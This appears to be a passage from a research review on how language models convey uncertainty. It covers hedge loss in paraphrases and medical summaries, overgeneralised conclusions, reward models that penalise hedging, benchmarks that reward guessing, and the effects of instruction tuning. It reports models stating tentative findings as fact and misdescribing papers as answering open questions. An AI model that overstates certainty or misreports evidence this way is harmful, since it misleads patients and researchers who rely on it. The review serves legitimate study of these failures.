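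Small open models did no better on a similar test. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, gave 19 models with up to 32 billion parameters 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which rates its confidence in each claim. Very high confidence requires strong evidence and high consensus, while medium confidence means suggestive evidence and competing schools of thought. When shown only the claim, Mistral 7B chose the right level 52.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 31.8%, both below the 53.9% they would have scored by always answering "high".

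The models' ratings also changed easily when the user disagreed. In one version of the prompt, the user mentioned researchers who thought the evidence was much weaker or stronger than it was. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell to 4.3%, then recovered to 38.1% when Koneru and colleagues added the assessment's description of the evidence. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 26.9% under the same pressure. Adding the evidence lowered it to 16.6%, and adding the assessment's list of research gaps lowered it to 11.7%. Describing what scientists don't know seems to have made this model easier to sway. Its accuracy rose to 47.3% when the prompt included the experts' explanation of their confidence, but that text usually names the confidence level.

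### Drawing conclusions from several studies

Polzak and colleagues' MedEvidence test comes close to measuring whether models state unsettled claims as settled. Its 284 questions, based on 100 Cochrane reviews, ask whether a treatment makes an outcome higher or lower than another treatment or no treatment does. The 24 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, received the studies that the reviewers had used and could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%.

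"Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion. The models did worst when this was the right answer, often choosing a firmer one that looked plausible. They did better when the right answer was "insufficient data", which means that no study had made the comparison or reported enough to analyse it. So models seem to identify missing results more easily than inconclusive ones.

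Models matched the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, and more often when the studies agreed. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where every individual study pointed to the reviewers' answer and on 41% of those where none did. This comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3 to decide which answer each study pointed to.

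A longer prompt that told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't remove the pattern. Judging the quality of a single trial is also hard for models. According to *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, earlier studies found that models were more than 85% accurate with a checklist whose answers they could extract from the text. With Cochrane's newer tool, which requires more judgement, accuracy was as low as 57% in one study.

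MedEvidence has models choose from a fixed list of answers, so it can't show whether a model would hedge in its own prose. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has models write Cochrane-style conclusions, but it scores the facts in those conclusions and doesn't directly test how well the models assess the quality of the evidence.

Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tested the same skill on computer science papers in *CalBrief*. They collected 16 sets of papers on topics such as AI agents and fact-checking, and wrote 96 takeaways, each a conclusion about a whole set. People checked every takeaway's support label, which was moderate for 61 and weak for 35. Only 12 of the labels were assigned by two annotators, who agreed on all of them.

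Models could tell the two groups apart, though not well. Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, chose the right label for 69% of the takeaways, compared with 64% for always answering "moderate". Fu and colleagues also report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance on the two labels, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rarer one. GPT-4o scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 0.56 and Gemini Flash 0.55, compared with 0.39 for always answering "moderate".

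When Fu and colleagues added "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as options, the average score of these three models fell from 0.53 to 0.22. The correct answers were always "moderate" or "weak", so every use of a new label counted as an error, and the drop doesn't by itself show excessive caution. Counting both new labels as "weak" raised Claude Sonnet's best score from 0.27 to 0.65, above its score with two options. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash didn't benefit in this way. So at least one model applied the cautious labels mostly to claims with weaker support.

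Fu and colleagues' own system, which assigned labels by fixed rules, downgraded 59 of the 61 moderately supported takeaways. It treated narrow claims as weak. For example, the claim that a method works best on a certain benchmark may be well supported even if nobody has tried the method elsewhere. Similarly, fourteen trials can establish that marovine lowers cholesterol without showing that it prevents heart attacks. Hedging the cholesterol claim would be a mistake, because that claim isn't about heart attacks.

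### Weighing mixed results

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Their benchmark, published in October 2026, covers drug effects on gene activity, gene-editing screens and human genetics. Each item gives a hypothesis (for example, that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells) and the results of up to 16 related experiments. The model estimates the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis, without seeing that test's result.

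The models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.752 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6-Sol, but their probabilities were less useful. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the test supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. Half of the hypotheses were true, and neither model scored significantly better than the 0.25 that a program would get by always saying 50%.

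The main reason was that their probabilities were too low. This may be less of a fault than it appears, because most drugs don't affect most genes, but Igoe and colleagues balanced the benchmark so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues also measured how far a single result moved each model's estimate, and whether the outcomes justified the change. They converted probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and estimated a slope β that is 1 if the changes are the right size on average and below 1 if they are too large. Suppose a result moves a model's estimate from 50% to 80%. The odds rise from 1 to 4, so the log-odds rise by ln 4 = 1.39. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model answering without written reasoning, β was 0.13, so the justified change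 was 0.13 × 1.39 = 0.18, or from 50% to about 54%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, but less than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The models also gave some kinds of evidence the wrong weight. In the drug experiments, all of them gave too little weight to results for other drugs with the same mechanism. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to summaries of genome-wide activity than to specific measurements that biologists consider more relevant.

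Igoe and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen3 model on such problems, and the best one reached an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained on two of the fields and tested on the third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses didn't. The model had therefore learned how confident to be in general, but it needed training in each field to judge the evidence there.

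These are numerical estimates about structured lab results, and a model might describe the same results differently in prose. Still, they show that frontier models have at least some ability to tell stronger support from weaker.

### Saying that nobody has studied a question

Models can find gaps in research when asked. *GAPMAP* (2025) reports that models identified both stated and implied gaps in biomedical papers with high accuracy. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested whether six current or very recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic mention such a gap in an ordinary answer.

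Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. All of the papers appeared after the models were trained. The models could search for earlier papers but not for the one that answered the question. They received each question in two separate sessions. In the first, Zyskind asked, as a researcher might, whether anyone had already studied the question. In the second, Zyskind gave them the papers from the first session and required a yes or no.

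| Model | Judged the question unstudied when it had to say yes or no | Said so plainly in its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

Most of the other answers acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. One question was whether a model can predict what personal information someone will share from a handful of their past decisions. GPT-6 Sol replied that researchers had "substantially" studied this, though the exact setting might still be open. In a separate answer about whether earlier research existed, it said no and gave a 30% probability that it did. When a question had a published answer and the models had the paper, they stated this plainly 88% to 100% of the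 time.

Closely related papers explain much of the vagueness. In another test, when Zyskind replaced the closest paper in the supplied list with one that only shared the topic, the share of vague answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six models, and from 70% to 18% for GPT-6 Astra. For example, if someone had tested a similar supplement with blood thinners, a model might call marovine's safety with blood thinners "partly studied", and a reader on warfarin could take that as reassurance.

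The problem may grow as models improve. Zyskind gave 22 models, some of them small and open, the same questions and papers. The models that scored higher on a general capability index made more accurate yes-or-no judgements but had larger gaps between those judgements and their ordinary answers. The correlation between capability and the size of the gap was 0.81.

Part of the gap comes from the yes-or-no format, which leaves no room for "partly", often a fair description of a research topic. The percentages also rely on other AI models' labels of the answers, and they may not carry over to medicine because nearly all the questions concern machine learning. The models' claims about specific papers are harder to excuse. In their answers to the 40 questions, they said 43 times that a paper answered the question or nearly did, and a separate check by GPT-6 Astra found 34 of these descriptions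 wrong. When Zyskind had the models that wrote the answers check the papers, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions.

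## Do models keep a source's hedges when they rewrite it?

Most of the studies so far needed the facts, repeated answers or an expert's grade to judge whether an answer's wording suited its claims. A rewrite can be judged without any of these, because it should keep the certainty of the source's wording. A paraphrase of "marovine may shorten colds" should express about as much doubt as "may" does. "Marovine shortens colds" would be a failure even if the model were confident in the claim and it later proved true.

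Even a faithful paraphrase can overstate the evidence, because authors often exaggerate their results in abstracts and introductions. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 10,000 claims from those sections of machine learning papers and scored how far each one went beyond the evidence in the same paper.

### Comparing a rewrite with its source

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define certainty distortion as a change in expressed certainty in a rewrite that should have kept the source's meaning. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, each source and its rewrite without labels and asked which text stated its main finding more confidently. The model could answer "clearly" or "slightly" for either text, or "no clear difference". The researchers tested each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

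Comparing two versions of a sentence directly can reveal changes in hedging that don't show up when each is scored separately. An older classifier that rates one sentence at a time gave almost the same score to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something about a disease (0.997) and a version in which they "strongly support" it (0.999).

To check the judge, 129 people compared pairs from a set of 240. They often disagreed about which text sounded more certain (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's rank correlation with the average human rating was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. So the judge predicts the average reader's rating better than a typical person does, but its judgment on any single pair is not very reliable.

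The judge also reported false changes in an early test. The researchers edited 100 sentences without changing their certainty, and the judge reported a change in 13. A distortion rate of about 10% could therefore be mostly noise.

### How often five models changed the certainty

The sources were 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased both kinds, and also rewrote the findings for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows the share of rewrites that expressed more or less certainty than the source.

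| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these changes were slight. If only changes rated "clearly" are counted, the rates for news fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Another classifier detected changes in 29% to 42% of the news rewrites. It also rates one sentence at a time, and it tends to miss increases in certainty.

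Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the firmest. Some imbalance is unavoidable within each group, since the certainty of a very tentative or very firm finding can move in only one direction. But the two groups were the same size, so this limit alone does not explain why the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

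Shortening a sentence often removes its hedges, but this explains only part of the added certainty. Shorter rewrites raised certainty more often, yet several models still raised it about half the time in news rewrites within one word of the source's length. Belem and colleagues also asked the models about each scientific claim separately and found almost no relation between their answers and the changes in certainty, so the models were not mainly strengthening claims that their own answers supported.

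### One sentence before and after

A paper in the science set says that if a birth is a positive life event, the happiness it brings "may be strongest when the event is first experienced". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dropped the "may" in its paraphrase, writing that, "considering birth as a positive life event", the happiness "is strongest during the first experience".

The paraphrase changes "may be" to "is", which turns a possibility into a fact. It also changes "if" to "considering", so the writer now takes the condition for granted. The original reads like an untested prediction, but someone with one child who reads the paraphrase could reasonably believe that researchers have found a second child to bring less happiness than the first.

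A hedge can also disappear gradually. When Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase their own output, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share whose certainty it had lowered barely changed. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings, which may be why they continued to lose hedges in later paraphrases.

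### Larger models, instructions and decoding

Larger models from the same families also changed certainty often. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 55.7% of rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. Models commonly sound more certain than the source, but GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it (31.0% of rewrites versus 15.1%).

Belem and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these reduced the average rate of changes in certainty from 64.3% to 41.9% for news and from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases. In the paraphrases, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4% and decreases from 23.9% to 20.7%. Increases therefore no longer outnumbered decreases, but the certainty of many sentences still changed, though some of the remaining changes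 are probably noise in the judge's ratings.

The main results used sampling, in which the model chooses each token with some randomness. With greedy decoding, in which it always takes the most probable token, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made the text more certain. So randomness doesn't explain the loss of hedges.

### Summaries that apply a finding too widely

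A summary can keep a hedge and still claim too much. "In one trial with 40 participants, marovine shortened colds" might become "marovine may shorten colds", which sounds cautious but leaves out that the result came from one small trial.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions that were broader than the source's. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped a quantity or a limit to particular people, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. One of the source papers reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "effective and safe" for these patients and did not mention the dose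 or the 26 weeks.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some of these changes are harmless, since people often turn "lowered" into "lowers" in ordinary speech and the result may well hold more widely. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the source had made the broader claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

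Two of their results seem to conflict with those of Belem and colleagues. An instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, and setting the randomness to zero lowered them by 76%. Both sets of results may be right, because the studies measured different things and had only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B. A request for accuracy is also less specific than "preserve the degree of certainty", since it doesn't tell a model to keep the limits of a finding. The accuracy instruction did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the share of its summaries that added a generalisation from 14% to 8%.

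In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) looked for a possible reason by showing 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain general claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The models rated these claims as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than most scientists did. A model that treats a broad claim as well supported may be more likely to write it, but this is a guess because the study didn't have the models write summaries.

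### Do people do any better?

People exaggerate science too. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies in which press releases sensationalised the papers they announced. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that about 30% of findings are inflated in media coverage. In their own news task, the share of rewrites that raised certainty ranged from 15% for GPT-5.4 to about 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two Gemini models. Some models were therefore below the 30% figure and others above it.

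They also ran their judge on news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. It detected a change in 23.9%, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models in the table. But the researchers had kept only findings whose news version earlier raters had judged a close match to the original, which probably excluded some of the worst human exaggerations. The journalists also had more than one sentence to work from.

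Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries of the same articles. The experts set a demanding standard, and a university press office might well have done worse.

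*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 18 reviews with the published human ones. The model was given a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. Two Cochrane editors, who didn't know who had written each summary, rated the limits of the evidence as sufficiently described in 64% of their ratings of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 36% of their ratings of the human ones. The sample was small and the editors co-wrote the study, but a prompt that asks for the limits of the evidence seems to get them more often than a bare request for a summary.

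### Whole documents

Most of the detailed evidence on hedges comes from single sentences. Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, using a judge that matches each claim with its counterpart before comparing their certainty. They haven't checked this judge against human ratings. In 500 scientific abstracts, the five models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In 800 X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences.

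Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found far more loss in 1,200 medical documents. They tracked claims marked by a cue such as "no", "likely", "possible" or "unclear", averaging nearly eight per document. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b summarised each document for clinicians and rewrote it for patients. The models left out between 45% and 67% of the marked claims. Of the claims they included, only 34% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became definite statements. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share with unchanged certainty to between 43% and 63%.

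The two studies' results differ so much partly because they count different things. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence, and most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions with no hedge. Du and colleagues counted only marked claims. They relied on rules and a list of 91 cues, so a rewrite that expressed the same doubt in different words could count as definite. This would affect the patient versions most, because they use the simplest language, and those versions did score worse.

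Failure to recognise hedges doesn't fully explain why the models don't keep them. When Du and colleagues directly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the marked claims into five levels, it classified 78% correctly.

Models can also drop signals other than hedges, such as who holds an opinion. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM answer questions from up to 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok. Some of the 40 answers stated a senator's opinion or a quoted source's worry as fact. The study covers one topic and had one annotator, but its findings match Mohammadi's pilot, where models dropped "most" and "many" from the supplied material.

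A summary's overall conclusion may stay the same even when details change. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* (Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan, 2025), ChatGPT-4 rewrote 275 abstracts of Cochrane cancer reviews, and none moved between the broad categories of conclusive, inconclusive and unclear. However, the rewrites scored higher than the published human summaries on a word-count measure of self-assured language. Because each review received only one category, the study can't show whether a particular finding lost its hedge.

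### When only some of the hedges disappear

None of these studies reports how the lost hedges are distributed within a document, so the effect on a summary of many findings has to be inferred. Suppose a summary includes four claims that the source hedged, and each has a 40% chance of becoming definite, roughly the rate that Du and colleagues found. If the losses are independent, about 84% of such summaries will keep the hedges on some claims and drop them from others.

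The hedges in the graded marovine answer put its four claims in the right order. Suppose a rewrite turns only the liver claim into a flat statement. That claim's decisiveness rises from 0.5 to 1, making it the firmest of the four, although its evidence comes from mice. The within-answer AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5, the same as if the rewrite had removed every hedge. Faithfulness falls only from 0.975 to 0.85, still well above the 0.60 of the answer with no hedges. A reader might also trust the liver claim more than they would in an answer with no hedges, because the hedges on the other claims make it look as if someone has already marked the doubtful ones.

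## Why do models state uncertain claims so plainly?

A model that rewrites a text loses hedges that someone else wrote, but a model that answers from its own knowledge has to supply the hedges itself, and it seldom does. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with the date only if it knew it (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model never declined to answer, even though its changing answers show that its confidence in each was low.

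Some of the causes researchers have proposed would make a model sound too confident overall, but wouldn't make its claims sound equally certain. The graded marovine answer had decisiveness scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If training raised each score by 0.1, the answer would be overconfident, but a reader could still see which claim was weakest. If training raised each by 0.7, all four claims would be stated as certain, because decisiveness can't go above 1. To explain why claims sound equally certain, a cause has to either push them all to the maximum or stop the wording from varying with the model's confidence.

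### Raters and reward models mark down hedges

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A program called a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers dislike hedges, the chatbot should learn to avoid them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for raters' dislike of hedging in four datasets that developers had used to train one reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The datasets had equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, so about 47% of hedged answers were preferred, which is only a slight bias. The paired answers also differed in content, so some hedged answers may have been rejected for other reasons. Raters didn't favour emphatic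 phrases such as "I'm certain" either.

The reward model's own preference was clearer. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested that reward model with four newer ones, including the top model in a public ranking. They changed only the opening of each answer, using either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of what a sensible reward model would do. Their accuracy in choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. For a question about Australia's capital, a reward model could therefore score a plain "Sydney" above a hedged "Canberra".

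The reward models' penalty for hedging seems to serve no purpose. When Fein and colleagues removed a single direction associated with hedging from the models' hidden states, the penalty shrank, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. After the removal, each model preferred plain wording for answers it had ranked correctly and hedged wording for those it had ranked wrongly.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with these reward models, so their effect on a chatbot's wording is an inference. The most direct evidence comes from an older study, in which Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3, all from 2022 or earlier. The original and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges. However, two chatbots in the same study, the smallest Llama 2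 and Claude Instant, hedged more than they emphasised.

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If every hedge lowers that score, whether or not the claim is sound, the chatbot scores highest by leaving out all hedges. Rater preference can therefore make the wording equally confident throughout an answer if the penalty is strong enough, although these tests used answers with only one claim. Reward models might also encourage vagueness, a poor substitute for hedging, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they favor vague statements more than people do.

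### Tests give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a date scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. Guessing scores higher on average at any confidence above zero, so a model tuned to do well on such tests should learn to guess.

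They propose penalising wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. For a model with confidence *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). The model that is 30% sure now expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 from guessing and should decline. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

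Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Some newer tests do penalise guesses, including AA-Omniscience, whose scoring appears to favour answering only when the chance of being right is above 0.5. Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model would gain by guessing. They didn't train models under different scoring rules to see how much the models' behaviour changed.

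The argument also explains guessing better than it explains plain wording. A grader that checks only the date would give "probably 1897" the same mark as "1897", so keeping the "probably" wouldn't lower the model's score. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can be signaled in many ways and that their analysis covers only the basic choice of what to say.

For long answers, they suggest counting any answer that contains a falsehood as an error. With the earlier confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.30, the four marovine claims would all be true only 9% of the time, assuming they are independent. An answer with just the cholesterol claim would be right 95% of the time. That rule would therefore reward leaving doubtful claims out rather than stating them flatly. The scoring incentive would lead models to guess too often, but it would make their wording equally confident throughout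 only if something else made the guesses sound like facts.

### Instruction tuning raises confidence

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests, usually with example answers and often with preference data. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this tuning. The models answered multiple-choice questions and then gave a numerical probability that each answer was right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

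| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error, stated number | Calibration error, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Academic subjects | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| Common sense | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

After tuning, stated confidence rose for every model on every test, usually by much more than accuracy. This didn't always make the models more overconfident. The base version of Llama stated confidence far below its accuracy on school science, and tuning closed most of that gap. Across the three models and three tests, the calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine cases, while the calibration of token probabilities worsened in all nine.

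Llama's stated confidence was also nearly the same on all three tests, both before and after tuning, although its accuracy varied. Tuning raised its stated confidence from just under 50% to just over 90% but didn't make it track accuracy any better. These figures are averages over whole tests, and giving a number on request is different from hedging in prose, but they suggest that tuning does more to raise confidence than to make it uniform.

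*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in five pairs of base and tuned models. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions, and the paper counted the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Tuning multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 50 to 1,768.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but by their own figures, the chat format accounts for more of it than they suggest. In a second comparison, with three pairs of models, they also gave the tuned models the bare prompts the base models had received. This removed about half of the extra errors for Mistral 7B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. Even with bare prompts, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models.

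Part of the problem has been attributed to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It minimises −ln σ(*m*), where *m* measures how much further the model has moved towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls from 0.127 when *m* is 2 to 0.018 when *m* is 4, but it never reaches zero. Increasing *m* therefore always lowers the loss, even when the model has no knowledge that favours either answer.

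In a stress test that trained Mistral 7B for eight passes through the data, capping *m* reduced the near-certain errors by 35%. After one pass, it reduced them by only 2% to 11%, depending on the model. An unlimited gap therefore seems to matter mainly during long training, and it can't account for most of the tenfold or larger increase.

Models state known and unknown facts in a similarly plain style, and some of this uniformity exists before any tuning, since even GPT-2 XL didn't hedge more when it lacked the relevant knowledge. This may be because hedges in the training text express the writers' own doubts. A biographer looks up a date of birth and states it plainly. A base model can learn from thousands of biographies to state dates of birth without hedging, even if it hasn't learned the particular date it is asked for. It would then use the same style whether or not it knew the fact.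 This explanation is a guess, but it fits the GPT-2 result better than any explanation based on tuning.

### The model's doubt may not reach its wording

Better wording can help only if a tuned model's uncertainty still helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones. But in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.71 for a tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same two sets of questions. They sampled answers with more randomness, which may explain part of the difference. So at least under some conditions, tuned models still have uncertainty that their wording could express.

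Ji and colleagues looked for where inside a model its wording becomes doubtful. They took the questions that a model had answered in the most and the least doubtful wording, and averaged its hidden states at the last token of the question, separately for each group. Subtracting the firm average from the doubtful one gives a direction. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (1.0, 0.2) for doubtful answers and (0.4, 1.0) for firm ones. The direction would be (0.6, −0.8). Adding half of it to a hidden state of (0.5, 0.5) would give (0.8, 0.1), which is closer to the doubtful average.

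In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding the direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound firmer. A direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others. Models therefore have something like an adjustable level of verbal doubt, but that level was only loosely related to how much a model's answers to the same question disagreed. The average correlation between the two was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.60 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

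The correlation for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was as low as 0.05 on one set of questions, but this exaggerates the problem because the model declined to answer 43% of them. If it answers "I don't know" every time, its answers agree perfectly, so semantic entropy counts it as certain while its wording counts as doubtful, even though there is no real mismatch.

Ji and colleagues then added the direction when they predicted a false answer, adding more of it the more the model's disagreement exceeded its verbal doubt. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all answers, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Only about a third of the drop in confident wrong answers came from wrong answers that gained a hedge, and the rest came mostly from refusals. Adding random directions of the same size also reduced confident wrong answers somewhat, and on the easiest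 questions it achieved most of the reduction.

The experiment shows that hidden states can control how doubtful an answer sounds, but it doesn't show that a model can vary the doubt it expresses from claim to claim. Ji and colleagues found the direction before the model had written anything, applied the same push to every token and tested only short answers. In the marovine answer, such a push might add doubt to the cholesterol claim as well as the liver claim.

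*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) suggests how claims with different confidence could end up with the same wording. In Qwen3-4B, plain assertion seems to be the default, and the model hedges only when internal features for uncertainty override it. If these features must reach a certain strength to override the default, the model could state claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45 equally plainly. This explanation directly predicts uniform wording, but the evidence comes from one small model.

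Studies of the confidence numbers that models state also suggest a gap between a model's internal information and what it says. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in perpendicular directions, so one can change without affecting the other. It interprets this as a failure to pass on information that the model has. That may be right, although the clinical results show that a probe can succeed by picking up vocabulary. These findings show where the gap occurs but not how it arose. Preference training could be one cause.

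### Long answers hedge less than short ones

Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested hedged the same unknown facts less often in long answers than in short ones, and none of the above explains why. *LoGU* (2024) had already called the lack of hedges in long answers "uncertainty suppression". Yang and colleagues suggest that practice with several facts at once makes single questions easy, which could explain why training on long answers carried over to short ones. They didn't test this or any other cause of the gap.

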